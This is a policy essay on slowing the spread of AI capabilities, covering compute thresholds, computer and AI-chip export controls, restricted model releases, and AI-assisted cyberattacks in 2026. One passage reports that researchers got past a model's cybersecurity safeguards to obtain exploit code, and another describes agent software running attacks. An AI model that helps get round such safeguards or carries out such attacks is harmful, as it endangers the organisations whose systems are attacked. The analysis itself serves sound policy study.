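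None of these laws includes run-time compute in its threshold. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that a small model can, within limits, imitate a larger one by doing more work on each answer. They cite a model with 4 billion parameters that matched OpenAI's larger reasoning model o3-mini when researchers had it combine many attempts at a problem. DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Chess engines have always played better with more computation per move. The small neural engine that Hamara and colleagues trained gained almost 500 points by searching six plies instead of two, with no extra training.

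Other gains come from what people build around a model. Goemans and colleagues give the example of Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger. It was the first such agent to find a previously unknown security flaw. Specialised data can help even more. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which it improved performance as much as a thousandfold increase in pretraining compute would have. On the tasks concerned, a model trained with 10^22 operations could then match one that had only just crossed the EU's higher threshold.

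Compute thresholds also miss narrow models. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, took only about 10^20 operations to train, according to Pilz and colleagues, who suggest that similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon. That is 100,000 times below the EU's higher threshold and a million times below California's. Lowering California's threshold would not bring such a tool under its law, because the law's definition covers only models with broad training data, general output and many possible uses, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

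Defenders of thresholds can accept most of this, because they do not expect a threshold to stop a capability from spreading. They see it as an inexpensive first filter for deciding which new models to examine closely. New general abilities are most likely to appear in the largest training runs, and the operations are easy to count before anyone has tested the model. Caputo also values that thresholds keep the burden on a few rich companies and away from ordinary users. Goemans and colleagues want rules for systems, companies and cloud providers to complement rules for models, not replace them.

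The laws fit this more modest purpose. In the EU, exceeding the compute threshold creates only a presumption of systemic risk. A company can contest it by showing that its model does not pose such a risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities warrant it. California's legislators acknowledged in the statute's findings, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and require further legislation.

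The defence seems right, but it means a threshold is useful only if, once the filter has picked out a model, tests find the dangerous ability and someone acts on the result before other developers can match it. If those developers need two years, as the secondary actor does in the example above, there is time to write new rules. If a comparable model is available for download within four to seven months, there is hardly time to finish a careful evaluation and warn the people who need to prepare.

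It also determines whether regulators should raise or lower the threshold. A threshold meant to cover only the newest models has to rise as frontier training runs grow, or it will cover dozens of unremarkable models. A threshold meant to block one particular ability would have to fall. At the sixfold annual rate, it would fall from 10^25 to about 1.3 × 10^21 operations in five years. That is about 1/240 of the 3.14 × 10^23 operations that OpenAI used to train GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. The rule would then apply to training runs costing roughly $20,000 at 2020 prices, which a university department or a determined hobbyist could afford.

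## Export controls: computers in the 1980s and 1990s, AI chips now

Export controls keep fast hardware out of certain countries so that those countries take longer to reach the same capabilities. They apply earlier than compute thresholds, which cover models whose developers already have the chips to train them. The United States has restricted computer exports in this way since the Cold War, and once applied the restrictions to a chess machine.

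### The seizure of Belle

In May 1982, customs officers at Kennedy Airport in New York impounded Belle, then the world champion chess computer. Ken Thompson, who was taking it to Moscow for a demonstration, arrived without it. Friedel (2020), in *Ken Thompson*, recalls that Mikhail Botvinnik, the former world chess champion who had issued the invitation, climbed into the plane's hold to look for the machine.

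Accounts differ on who seized Belle. According to a *Washington Post* story, copied to an online discussion group that June by asa (1982) in *Can You Top This?*, customs agents spotted the crate and asked the Commerce Department whether its contents could help the Soviet Union, and the department decided they could. The agents were working on Operation Exodus, a new programme to prevent the loss of American technology, which had made 370 seizures in nine months. McIlroy (2018), who was Thompson's head of department, also names Customs in *Peter Adams photos*. According to Chess Programming Wiki, the State Department took Belle while it was on its way to a tournament. Both details are probably wrong, since the newspaper and the people involved agree that Customs took the machine and that it was going to a demonstration.

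The date is uncertain by about a week. Friedel remembers arriving the day before the Soviet Victory Day holiday, which fell on Sunday 9 May, and McIlroy remembers Customs calling Bell Laboratories on a Friday. Together these memories suggest 7 May, but the newspaper's "about three weeks ago" suggests the middle of the month. Customs released Belle after a month or slightly more, when Bell Laboratories agreed to pay a fine. McIlroy calls the fine modest, the wiki lists it as $600, and a contributor to bigo's thread remembers $800.

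Commerce would not explain what made a chess computer sensitive. Thompson told the *Post* that the parts were on sale in the United States, and that Belle's only military use would be to drop it out of an aeroplane. Thompson and Joe Condon had also made the design public, giving the machine's speed at a conference in 1981 and publishing a paper on its hardware in 1982. So although the seizure kept Belle from reaching Moscow, people there could still learn how to build a similar machine.

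Home machines matched Belle's rating about six years after the seizure, or nine by the Swedish ratings. Chess Programming Wiki's *USOCCC 1985* records that a machine from Fidelity had already won an open American championship in June 1985. Belle came fifth, also behind two machines from Novag, another maker of home chess computers. But Belle lost only one of its six games and never met the winner, and the manufacturers could enter faster hardware than they sold. Even so, if Belle's playing strength had been worth protecting, an export ban could have protected it for only three to nine years, after which a Soviet buyer could have got the same strength from a home chess computer.

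### From 195 to 190,000 MTOPS

In the 1990s the United States controlled computer exports by speed, measured in MTOPS (millions of theoretical operations per second). Exporters needed a licence for any machine above a set level. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, explain that the controls were fairly simple to run at first, because the world had only a few supercomputers and American firms made almost all of them. Japan made most of the rest, and had agreed in 1984 to coordinate its sales with the United States.

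In January 1996 the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers. Western Europe and Japan needed no licences, while countries such as Iran and Libya could buy practically nothing. China, Russia, India and Pakistan were in the third tier, where the level depended at first on whether the buyer was civilian or military. The table shows the main changes for that tier. (The first two levels applied to exports more generally.)

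| Date | Level for civilian buyers, MTOPS | Level for military buyers, MTOPS |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | 195 |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 (announced) | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The government raised the civilian level 27-fold in the six years after January 1996, doubling it about every 16 months. This roughly matched the improvement in home computers, which doubled in speed about every 18 months in the same period, according to Hyatt's figures for Crafty.

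It did so deliberately. According to *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audited the government for Congress, manufacturers expected to have an eight-processor machine of 26,000 MTOPS widely on sale by early 2001. Officials thought that nobody could control such a common product, so the White House set the level slightly higher, at 28,000. The 2002 increase followed the same logic. The new level let companies sell a popular type of server that would reach 190,000 MTOPS with 32 of Intel's new Itanium chips.

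McLoughlin and Fergusson also note that most new desktop computers of 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. In 1996, a civilian buyer in China had needed a licence for a machine of that speed, so controlled speeds took about eight years to reach ordinary desktops. Desktops took about as long to match Deep Blue at chess, but better programs supplied part of that gain. The MTOPS comparison reflects hardware alone and starts from a computer well below the fastest of its day.

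### The level below which control fails

The 1996 levels came largely from *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford University study commissioned by the Commerce and Defense Departments. It sought to define the "limits of controllability", the speed below which an export control could no longer work.

According to GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), Goodman and colleagues judged whether a computer could be controlled by looking at six features: its power, how easily the owner can upgrade it, its size, the number of units sold, whether resellers handle it, and the price of the cheapest version. A room-sized machine that the manufacturer installs for a few dozen customers is much easier to track than a small one that dealers sell by the thousand. They counted a machine as uncontrollable once government and industry were no longer willing to pay for tracking it.

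They expected this to happen about two years after a machine went on open sale. By then the first buyers would be replacing it, and the manufacturer might not know where the old machines had gone. They concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable in 1995 and that 7,000 MTOPS machines would be by 1997. Many American military programs ran on machines of about 7,000 MTOPS, or of 10,000 and above, so controls above 7,000 MTOPS could still restrict access to computers with military uses.

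This two-year rule matters when using the chess record to make predictions about export controls. A hardware control fails once enough machines are in circulation for some to reach the buyers it is meant to exclude, which happens long before every household has one. The eight or nine years that desktops took to match Deep Blue are therefore an upper estimate of how long a control will last.

The study's evidence did not persuade GAO. It found that the study did not calculate what tracking would cost and gave only vague cut-offs for the six features. For example, the number of units at which tracking becomes difficult ranged from 200 to several thousand. Officials had relied on the study but could not explain why they set the military level at 2,000 MTOPS when the study classed everything below 4,000 as uncontrollable. No one had assessed what China or Russia could do with the machines, although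 this was part of Stanford's task. The study's principal author said the government did not collect the necessary data.

The Stanford group's second study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (Goodman, Wolcott and Homer, 1998), set out three conditions for a useful control: an important military problem must require a fast computer, a hostile country must have the scientists and the military means to work on that problem, and the computer must have features that make it possible to control. The group concluded that controls were still viable but "much weaker than in the past", because few applications clearly met all three.

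### Clusters

By 2000 GAO judged the whole system ineffective, mainly because buyers could connect many uncontrolled computers into a cluster. The Commerce Department's technical advisers had reported in May 1999 that people had built clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS from parts anyone could buy. That was two and a half times the level the White House set the following year. In theory, about 20 of the fastest mass-market processors of August 2000, at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS each, would together reach 70,000 MTOPS.

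The skills needed to build clusters had spread too. Officials at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, told GAO that people in China and India had them. One Indian centre advertised its own cluster design while it was on the Commerce Department's list of buyers suspected of weapons work. An analysis from Lawrence Livermore, another weapons laboratory, warned that ignoring clusters "leads to a false sense of security".

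MTOPS was also a poor measure of what a computer could do, because it depended mostly on the processor's clock rate and left out the speed of memory and of the connections between processors. In 1997, a group of experts found that real performance could differ from the rated figure by a factor of two.

This weakness makes the comparison with clusters less damning than it looks. A cluster rated at 70,000 MTOPS would perform much worse than a single machine with the same rating on problems where the processors constantly exchange data. The Los Alamos officials also said that a cluster was harder to run than to build, because its owners had to schedule hundreds of jobs by hand. But a government that bases its export controls on MTOPS cannot easily defend them by saying that MTOPS is misleading.

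GAO also criticized how officials justified each increase. The law required the president to tell Congress about every military use that a higher level would make possible. The Stanford group had listed 172 such programs that ran on computers up to 28,000 MTOPS, but the president's report of August 2000 mentioned only 22. GAO recommended that the Defense Department determine which countermeasures the United States would need if other countries obtained this computing power anyway. Commerce and Defense broadly accepted the findings and said they were already reviewing the subject, but they could not show GAO any such review.

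### The case for keeping them

The best argument for the controls came from the Energy Department, which designs American nuclear weapons. It concluded in June 1998 that fast computers could help China's nuclear programme more than any other, particularly if a treaty banned testing. China had data from past tests to check its simulations against, and could use the simulations to improve its warheads without new explosions. After their tests that May, India and Pakistan could make better use of machines of only 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. A country starting a nuclear programme would gain little, because personal computers were good enough for the simple weapons it could build.

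This argument supports a narrow control, aimed at countries that already have everything else they need. McLoughlin and Fergusson similarly argue that computing power cannot replace test data, which nuclear states guard closely, but that a country with the data can use computing power to test less and hide its progress.

Supporters could also point out that few suppliers existed outside the control system. The computer industry argued that foreign buyers would go elsewhere, but GAO found in 1998 that subsidiaries of American companies dominated the market abroad, and that Japan, Germany and Britain had similar controls. Russia, China and India made fast computers of their own, but GAO believed they were limited. Those countries could not readily get machines above 2,000 MTOPS from foreign suppliers without restrictions.

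The earlier record also gave some support. From 1949 to 1994 the United States and its allies kept advanced technology from the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. McLoughlin and Fergusson credit CoCom with contributing to the "woeful state" of Soviet-bloc technology that became visible after the Cold War. But the Soviet economy had many other problems, so it is hard to say how much of the backwardness CoCom caused.

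The enforcement record can support either side. After the 1996 change, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory illegally obtained IBM computers (17 according to GAO, 16 according to McLoughlin and Fergusson). IBM's subsidiary pleaded guilty and paid the maximum fine of $8.5 million. After two years of negotiations, Russia agreed to move the machines to a commercial centre. In 1997 a Hong Kong distributor allegedly sold a Sun Microsystems computer to a Chinese military institute without a licence, and the computer came back to the United States that November. Both cases show that weapons laboratories wanted the controlled machines, which suggests that the alternatives were worse. But the Russian laboratory could use its computers for up to two years, and nobody knows how many other sales went unnoticed.

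American officials could visit a site and confirm that a computer was there, but they found it difficult to establish what its owner used it for. China allowed no visits until 1998, and in January 2002 the backlog of visits was about 700.

In January 2001 Bill Clinton recommended that Congress repeal the law behind the controls, because no meaningful standard for them existed. Congress kept the law, and the House voted down a repeal 217 to 207 in May 2003. In December 2005 the countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, CoCom's looser successor, replaced MTOPS with a measure based on trillions of calculations per second.

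### AI chips from 2022 to December 2026

The AI chip controls that began in October 2022 handle clusters better than the old rules did, because they apply to the chip instead of the finished computer. The first version covered chips that combined fast computation with the fast links to other chips that large clusters need. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded by selling versions with slower links in China. In 2023 the United States extended the rules to those versions, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within the new limits.

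Policy has since changed direction several times. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* reports that the Trump administration stopped exports of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. Donald Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, then arranged sales of the H200, a much more powerful chip. Nvidia would send the chips through the United States, where the government would collect a 25% tariff.

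In 2026 American officials approved H200 sales to a growing number of Chinese companies, but few chips arrived. In mid-July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) described deliveries as negligible. That week Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

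By then the Chinese government was restricting the trade as well. James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries went to ByteDance and Tencent in August, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case. The United States had reportedly licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland. Meanwhile, Chinese-made chips had taken over much of the domestic market.

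Nvidia itself ended H200 sales in China on 17 November, when its acting chief executive, Colette Kress, announced the decision, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The United States had issued new export rules the previous day, and Huang had stepped down as chief executive the week before. Nvidia also set up a board committee on national security and export controls. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quotes the company's new chair, Harvey Jones, on how "national security dynamics" were changing its market.

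The rules on paper are a poor guide to how many chips a country gets. In the middle of 2026, American policy towards the H200 was fairly permissive, but Chinese companies received hardly any of the chips. Anyone who dated the relaxation from the first licences would expect Chinese developers to have caught up by using chips that they mostly had not received.

Licensed sales are also only one source of chips. Technopolis News mentions an investigation of a firm over the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. A Chinese company can keep chips abroad and use them over the internet to train and run its models. An inspector who checked, as in the 1990s, that every chip was in its proper place would still not know who was using it or for what.

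### How much delay the chip controls add

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, projected in 2024 that developers without access to better chips would reach frontier capabilities two to three years after the leaders. It assumed that the controls would work perfectly, their technical limits would not change, and better algorithms would remain available to everyone. Under those conditions, it expected developers limited to older chips to pay about ten times as much for a training run by 2027.

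The delay formula gives a similar result. A developer whose money buys a tenth as much computation has to wait until better algorithms cut the compute needed to a tenth. That takes 25 months if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and 15 months if they become six times as efficient.

The formula also shows why chip controls should work less well on language models than they would have on chess engines. The controls slow the growth of a follower's hardware, h, but do not affect algorithmic progress, a. The table shows how many years a follower needs to close a hundredfold lead in computing power.

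| Follower's situation | Chess, rates of 2013 to 2021 | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and algorithms both improve | 6.6 | 2.1 |
| Chips stop improving | 10.6 | 2.6 |
| Algorithms stop improving | 17.7 | 13 |

Freezing a follower's hardware would have delayed it by four years in chess. For language models the delay is about five months, because most of their progress comes from algorithms. Keeping better algorithms from the follower would add 11 years, but export controls can't stop ideas from spreading, as Belle's published design showed. The estimates for chips are also somewhat high, since Chinese manufacturers keep improving their own.

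The measured gap is shorter than CNAS projected. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were four to seven months behind the frontier in 2026. Unless Chinese companies would have been ahead of American ones without the controls, the controls added at most those four to seven months. Followers have probably beaten the projection partly because they trained on the answers of leading models, and partly because the controls were never as tight as CNAS assumed.

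Supporters of export controls reasonably reply that gains from algorithms (a) and hardware (h) are not really separate. Researchers need computing power to find better algorithms, so a shortage of chips should slow both. The chess record supports this argument, since a programmer with one PC could not have tested changes to Stockfish as fast as the volunteers' computers did.

However, the programmer with one PC could download Stockfish and copy its methods. A shortage of chips slows a follower's own discoveries but does not stop it from using other people's. How much the controls slow a country's algorithmic progress therefore depends on how well the leading companies keep their methods secret. A country with few chips would lose little if every method became public within weeks, but it would have to rediscover everything with less equipment if the leaders revealed nothing and nobody could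 learn from their models' answers.

Critics worry more that a ban could strengthen China's chip industry over the long term, by giving Chinese chipmakers the customers and revenue they need to improve until China no longer needs American chips. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". The American computer industry made much the same argument in the 1990s, but GAO found few foreign competitors at the time.

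The argument that export controls help Chinese chipmakers is more convincing now that their chips are selling well at home. But China also limited imports of the H200 when the United States was willing to allow them, which suggests that it would have protected its chipmakers anyway. Selling China more chips might have slowed its chipmakers' growth somewhat, but it would also have given Chinese AI companies more computing power immediately. It is not obvious that this would be a good trade for the United States.

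### What a chip control can prevent

People who disagree about whether chip controls work often have different aims in mind. A control might stop a country from reaching a new capability first, from obtaining one that others already have, or from running a capable model on a large scale. The evidence is quite different for each aim.

Chip controls have a reasonable chance of stopping a country from being first. The frontier usually needs the largest training runs, and better algorithms help the leader as much as the follower, so they don't offset a tenfold shortage of chips. In 1997 no PC could beat Kasparov at tournament speed, even with the best software of the time. Controls can still fail, because a better method can make up for slower hardware, as it did when Cray Blitz won the 1983 championship. A company with fewer chips could do the same in AI.

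Export controls are unlikely to contain an existing AI capability once a developer has published the model's weights, because running the model takes so few chips. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so 11 of them can hold even the 1.5 terabytes of Kimi K3, and a smuggler could fit 11 chips in a car. Smaller models run on a gaming card. Similarly, the MTOPS limits on computers in the 1990s could not stop anyone from designing the earliest type of atomic bomb, which engineers had first done with slide rules, as McLoughlin and Fergusson point out.

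Chips matter most directly for the third aim, limiting how many copies of a model a country can run. Someone who has downloaded Kimi K3 can run one copy on 11 H200s. A company with 100,000 H200s, reportedly the most that each licensed Chinese company could buy, could run about 9,000 copies. Each copy can handle many requests at once, and the number of users or automated agents it supports depends on how long their tasks are. The total still rises roughly in proportion to the number of chips.

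Algorithmic progress weakens this limit by letting a country do more with the same chips, but it does not reduce the relative advantage of a country with more chips. According to Gundlach and colleagues, better algorithms cut the cost of running a model of fixed ability about threefold each year. After two years, 1,000 chips can therefore do the work that once took 9,000. But if two countries use equally good software, the one with ten times as many chips can still run ten times as many copies.

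Whether the limit helps therefore depends on the danger. If a few copies of a model are enough to design a weapon, a shortage of chips gives almost no protection once the weights are public. It gives more protection against harms that need many copies, such as attacking thousands of companies' networks at once or watching the communications of a whole population. The shortage also matters for competition between countries, because thousands of copies working as researchers or programmers could speed up a country's science and AI development, much as the volunteers' computers sped up Stockfish.

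A control with this aim has to cover the chips a company uses as well as those it owns. The licences of 2026 kept most of ByteDance's and Tencent's allowances outside mainland China, but a copy of an AI model running in a foreign data centre is as useful to its owner as one running in Beijing. Keeping the chips abroad does let the United States and the host country switch them off later, which they could not do if the chips were in China.

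## Restricted access to models: how much time it buys

Governments and AI companies can also restrict access to a finished model, whatever chips its would-be users own. They did this several times in 2026, mainly because of what new models could do in cybersecurity.

### What each restriction denies, and to whom

When a company keeps a model's weights private, customers can use the model only on the company's servers, where the company can refuse dangerous requests, look for signs of misuse and close accounts. Someone with a copy of the weights can remove the safeguards, and nobody can take the copy back. Keeping the weights private therefore mainly affects people who want to use the model unsupervised, including researchers and businesses with honest reasons.

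In a limited release, a company lets only selected organisations use the model. The purpose is usually to let defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers have an equally good tool. But most defenders are not selected, so they have to wait for access as the attackers do.

A government review before release lets officials learn what a model can do while the public waits for access. Officials can then warn people who are at risk or ask the company for better safeguards. The review does not restrict how the company uses the model internally. An article in Lawfare describes this as a serious gap, because some of the worst future risks might come from models that companies use only internally.

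### The restrictions of 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make it generally available. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

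Anthropic gave access to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and promised up to $100 million in free use. It expected AI to advance substantially within months, but thought defending the world's computer systems might take years. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations, many of them in power, water and healthcare, in more than 15 countries. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards.

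A week later, Anthropic released a newer model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 was available to the public and had classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful cybersecurity work. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Both versions were available for three days. On 12 June the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, from accessing them. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) notes that the ban covered the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both versions for everyone.

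The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and to write code that exploited one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model Anthropic tested could write the same code, including Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.7 and Anthropic's own, much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in that finding. But if the finding is right, the order withheld something that people could easily get elsewhere, and it also took Mythos 5 away from the defenders using it.

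Anthropic then trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again from 26 June and lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, as the Commerce Secretary confirmed (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Fable 5 was available again on 1 July.

The third kind of restriction, government review, has a more formal basis in an executive order of 2 June. The order told agencies to develop a classified test of models' cyber abilities, which the National Security Agency administers, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). A model above a certain level becomes a "covered frontier model". According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the voluntary framework has the developer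 give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The defenders chosen as partners therefore have to wait for the review too.

An earlier draft set the period at 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. The final order rules out using the framework to create a mandatory licence. The *Lawfare* critique still considers government review a kind of licensing in practice, with unknown standards and contested legal authority.

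### Restrictions of weeks against a gap of months

| Restriction or gap | Length |
|---|---|
| Withdrawal of Fable 5 | 19 days |
| Government access under the June framework | Up to 30 days |
| From Mythos Preview's limited release to Fable 5's public release | 63 days |
| Open-weight models behind the frontier, general ability | 4–7 months |
| Open-weight models behind the frontier, cyber ability, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
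| Anthropic's forecast for rivals to match Mythos Preview | 6–12 months |

These periods overlap, so they should not be added together. Suppose an open-weight developer will match a new model six months after it is completed. If government review takes up the first month, the open-weight model still arrives on the same date, five months after the review ends.

Releasing a frontier model later delays the open-weight model that matches it only if the open-weight developer needs something from the release. That may well be the case, since developers can train models on other models' outputs. A 30-day review could then delay open-weight developers by up to 30 days, but probably by less, because they also make progress by other means.

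How people use the waiting time matters more. In October, Mythos Preview still scored higher than the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cyber index, so the Glasswing partners had at least six months of access before an open-weight model matched it.

However, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, also from April, scored almost as high, and Anthropic described it in June as publicly available. Anthropic could keep its own model from attackers, but they could still use OpenAI's nearly equal one. OpenAI could still supervise people who used GPT-5.5 through its servers, so keeping the weights private remained useful after the limited release had lost most of its advantage.

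### What happened when capable models became cheap

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), a warning about attacks by AI agents. The NCSC had seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers used software that security firms had designed to test their clients' defences, and that lets a model carry out much of an attack by itself. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC attributed the low cost of these attacks largely to the wide availability of this software, combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

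The resellers sell access to models whose weights are still private. A company can supervise its customers only if it knows who they are or at least notices what they are doing. If a reseller hides the real user behind many ordinary accounts, private weights give less protection than they appear to.

Artex was the most widely used attack program in November. It was reportedly behind a break-in at the European Commission in October, and the FBI warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. Such programs work faster than human attackers, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. But the NCSC found that they exploited no new weaknesses, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen. They are also easy to detect for now, because they make so many attempts.

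These attacks did not require a model as good as Mythos Preview. Another Lawfare article describes an evaluation of Kimi 2.5, an open-weight model from January 2026. On structured cybersecurity tasks, Kimi 2.5 was competitive with closed models released at most about two months earlier, though it was worse at finding and exploiting flaws. Models good enough for much of the autumn's activity had therefore probably been free to download for months before the NCSC saw the rise. If so, attackers needed time after the models were released to build tools around them and learn to use them.

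The evidence on damage is mixed. In early November the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, warned of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, reported that experts at that time had not yet seen exploitation increase in line with the number of flaws being discovered. The report three weeks later of a marked rise may be compatible with this, because it concerned old weaknesses, such as forgotten keys and unprotected connections, while the earlier comparison was with the many newly discovered flaws.

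### Toner's case for using the delay to adapt

Helen Toner, who writes about AI policy, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that governments should expect dangerous abilities to spread and use the time before they do. She calls this time an "adaptation buffer", which begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and ends when the ability is widely available.

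Any fixed level of ability needs less and less computing power, so a government that wants to stop terrorists from getting a particular ability has to control smaller and smaller computers, eventually including gaming graphics cards. Monitoring only the most advanced systems is easier, because developers train them on a few enormous computers.

Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors would start with large enrichment plants and eventually investigate anyone with enough land, because soil contains traces of uranium. Real nuclear controls do not have this problem. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* notes that these controls took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, but were at least partly enforceable because bombs depend on enriched uranium.

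Toner therefore thinks that a permanent ban on access would be invasive and ineffective. A temporary delay is still useful, and so is an earlier warning. Tests that reveal a danger three months sooner give defenders as much extra time as keeping the model private for three more months.

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) note in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that restricting access becomes harder as more companies develop advanced AI, and that it blocks useful applications along with harmful ones. They recommend also reducing the harm expected from an ability once it has spread to a given extent.

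Toner says that the approach could still fail because the buffer might be too short or several threats might arrive at once. A new technique could also suddenly make models that people have already downloaded much better at hacking. The attack programs of autumn 2026 are at least a mild example, since they made existing models more useful to attackers. Toner also limits the argument to misuse by people and is less hopeful that society could adapt to AI systems that humans cannot control.

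### Which defences fit into the delay

Whether a delay of about six months is useful depends on how long the defences take. The table sorts some of them by a rough estimate of that time. The estimates in the last two rows are guesses, because nobody has tried most of these measures at full scale.

| Time available | Defences that could be finished |
|---|---|
| Three months | Patching known flaws in well-staffed software projects, turning on multi-factor login, removing forgotten keys, taking unnecessary systems off the internet |
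| A year | Automating patches in large organisations, training infrastructure operators, planning recovery from a major attack, screening orders for synthetic DNA |
| Ten years | Replacing old control systems in power and water plants, rewriting old programs in safer languages, developing vaccines that work against whole families of viruses |

There is good evidence that some defenders can act within three months. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single version of the Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview. Companies using an Anthropic tool based on a weaker public model patched over 2,100 flaws in their own code in three weeks. The UK Government's *When AI leaves the lab* describes weekly sessions in which government staff used frontier models to search public government code for flaws.

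Patching was slower for open-source software, which often has only volunteers to maintain it. In an update on 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic estimated that its own scans would find nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source projects. By then it had reported about 530 to the maintainers, who had patched 75. Some maintainers could not keep up and asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

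If maintainers patched 75 flaws every six weeks, patching 3,900 would take six years. That estimate is too pessimistic, because Anthropic had only just begun reporting many of the flaws, a typical patch took two weeks, and Anthropic probably missed some patches. At ten times the pace, the work would take seven months, about as long as the cyber gap. But a patch protects nobody until people install it, and AI will keep finding flaws in the meantime.

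Software flaws are also easier to address than the other risks. On 1 December the NCSC advised organisations to expose less to the internet and to patch within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). A small company can take a forgotten server offline in an afternoon, but a hospital that has to test every update on its medical equipment will probably need far longer before it can patch safely within hours.

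Power and water companies are in a worse position, since much of their equipment was built to run for decades. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years and blames years of underspending on technology. No delay measured for language models is long enough for these companies to replace that equipment, so they will have to rely on temporary measures, such as disconnecting it from the internet and practising how to run it by hand.

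AI can speed up defence as well as attack. Many Glasswing partners use Mythos Preview both to find flaws and to write patches. The June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (The White House, 2026), gave agencies 30 days to set up a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing flaws. It also directed them to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including the most advanced models where appropriate.

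But David Chismon, one of the NCSC's chief technology officers, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automatic defences are not yet reliable enough. Attackers can also tolerate more mistakes. A failed attack usually does them very little harm, whereas an automatic defence that shuts down the wrong system can do as much damage as an intruder.

The buffer is therefore long enough for the quick repairs that would have stopped most of the attacks the NCSC saw in 2026, but too short for rebuilding. Toner's approach still seems better than relying on permanent restriction, provided governments start the rebuilding long before a particular model makes it urgent.

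### Could more secrecy make the delay longer?

A developer might try to lengthen the six-month delay by withholding a model's weights and the methods used to build it, and by restricting who can use the model and so see its outputs. Followers would then have no weights to copy and no outputs to imitate, and they would have to rediscover the methods.

The delay formula suggests that, at the rates of progress for language models, a follower would take 2.1 years to catch up with a leader that has a hundred times its computing power. If secrecy halved the follower's algorithmic progress, it would take 3.7 years. Nobody knows whether secrecy could slow followers that much, but even a smaller slowdown would delay them longer than a 30-day review would.

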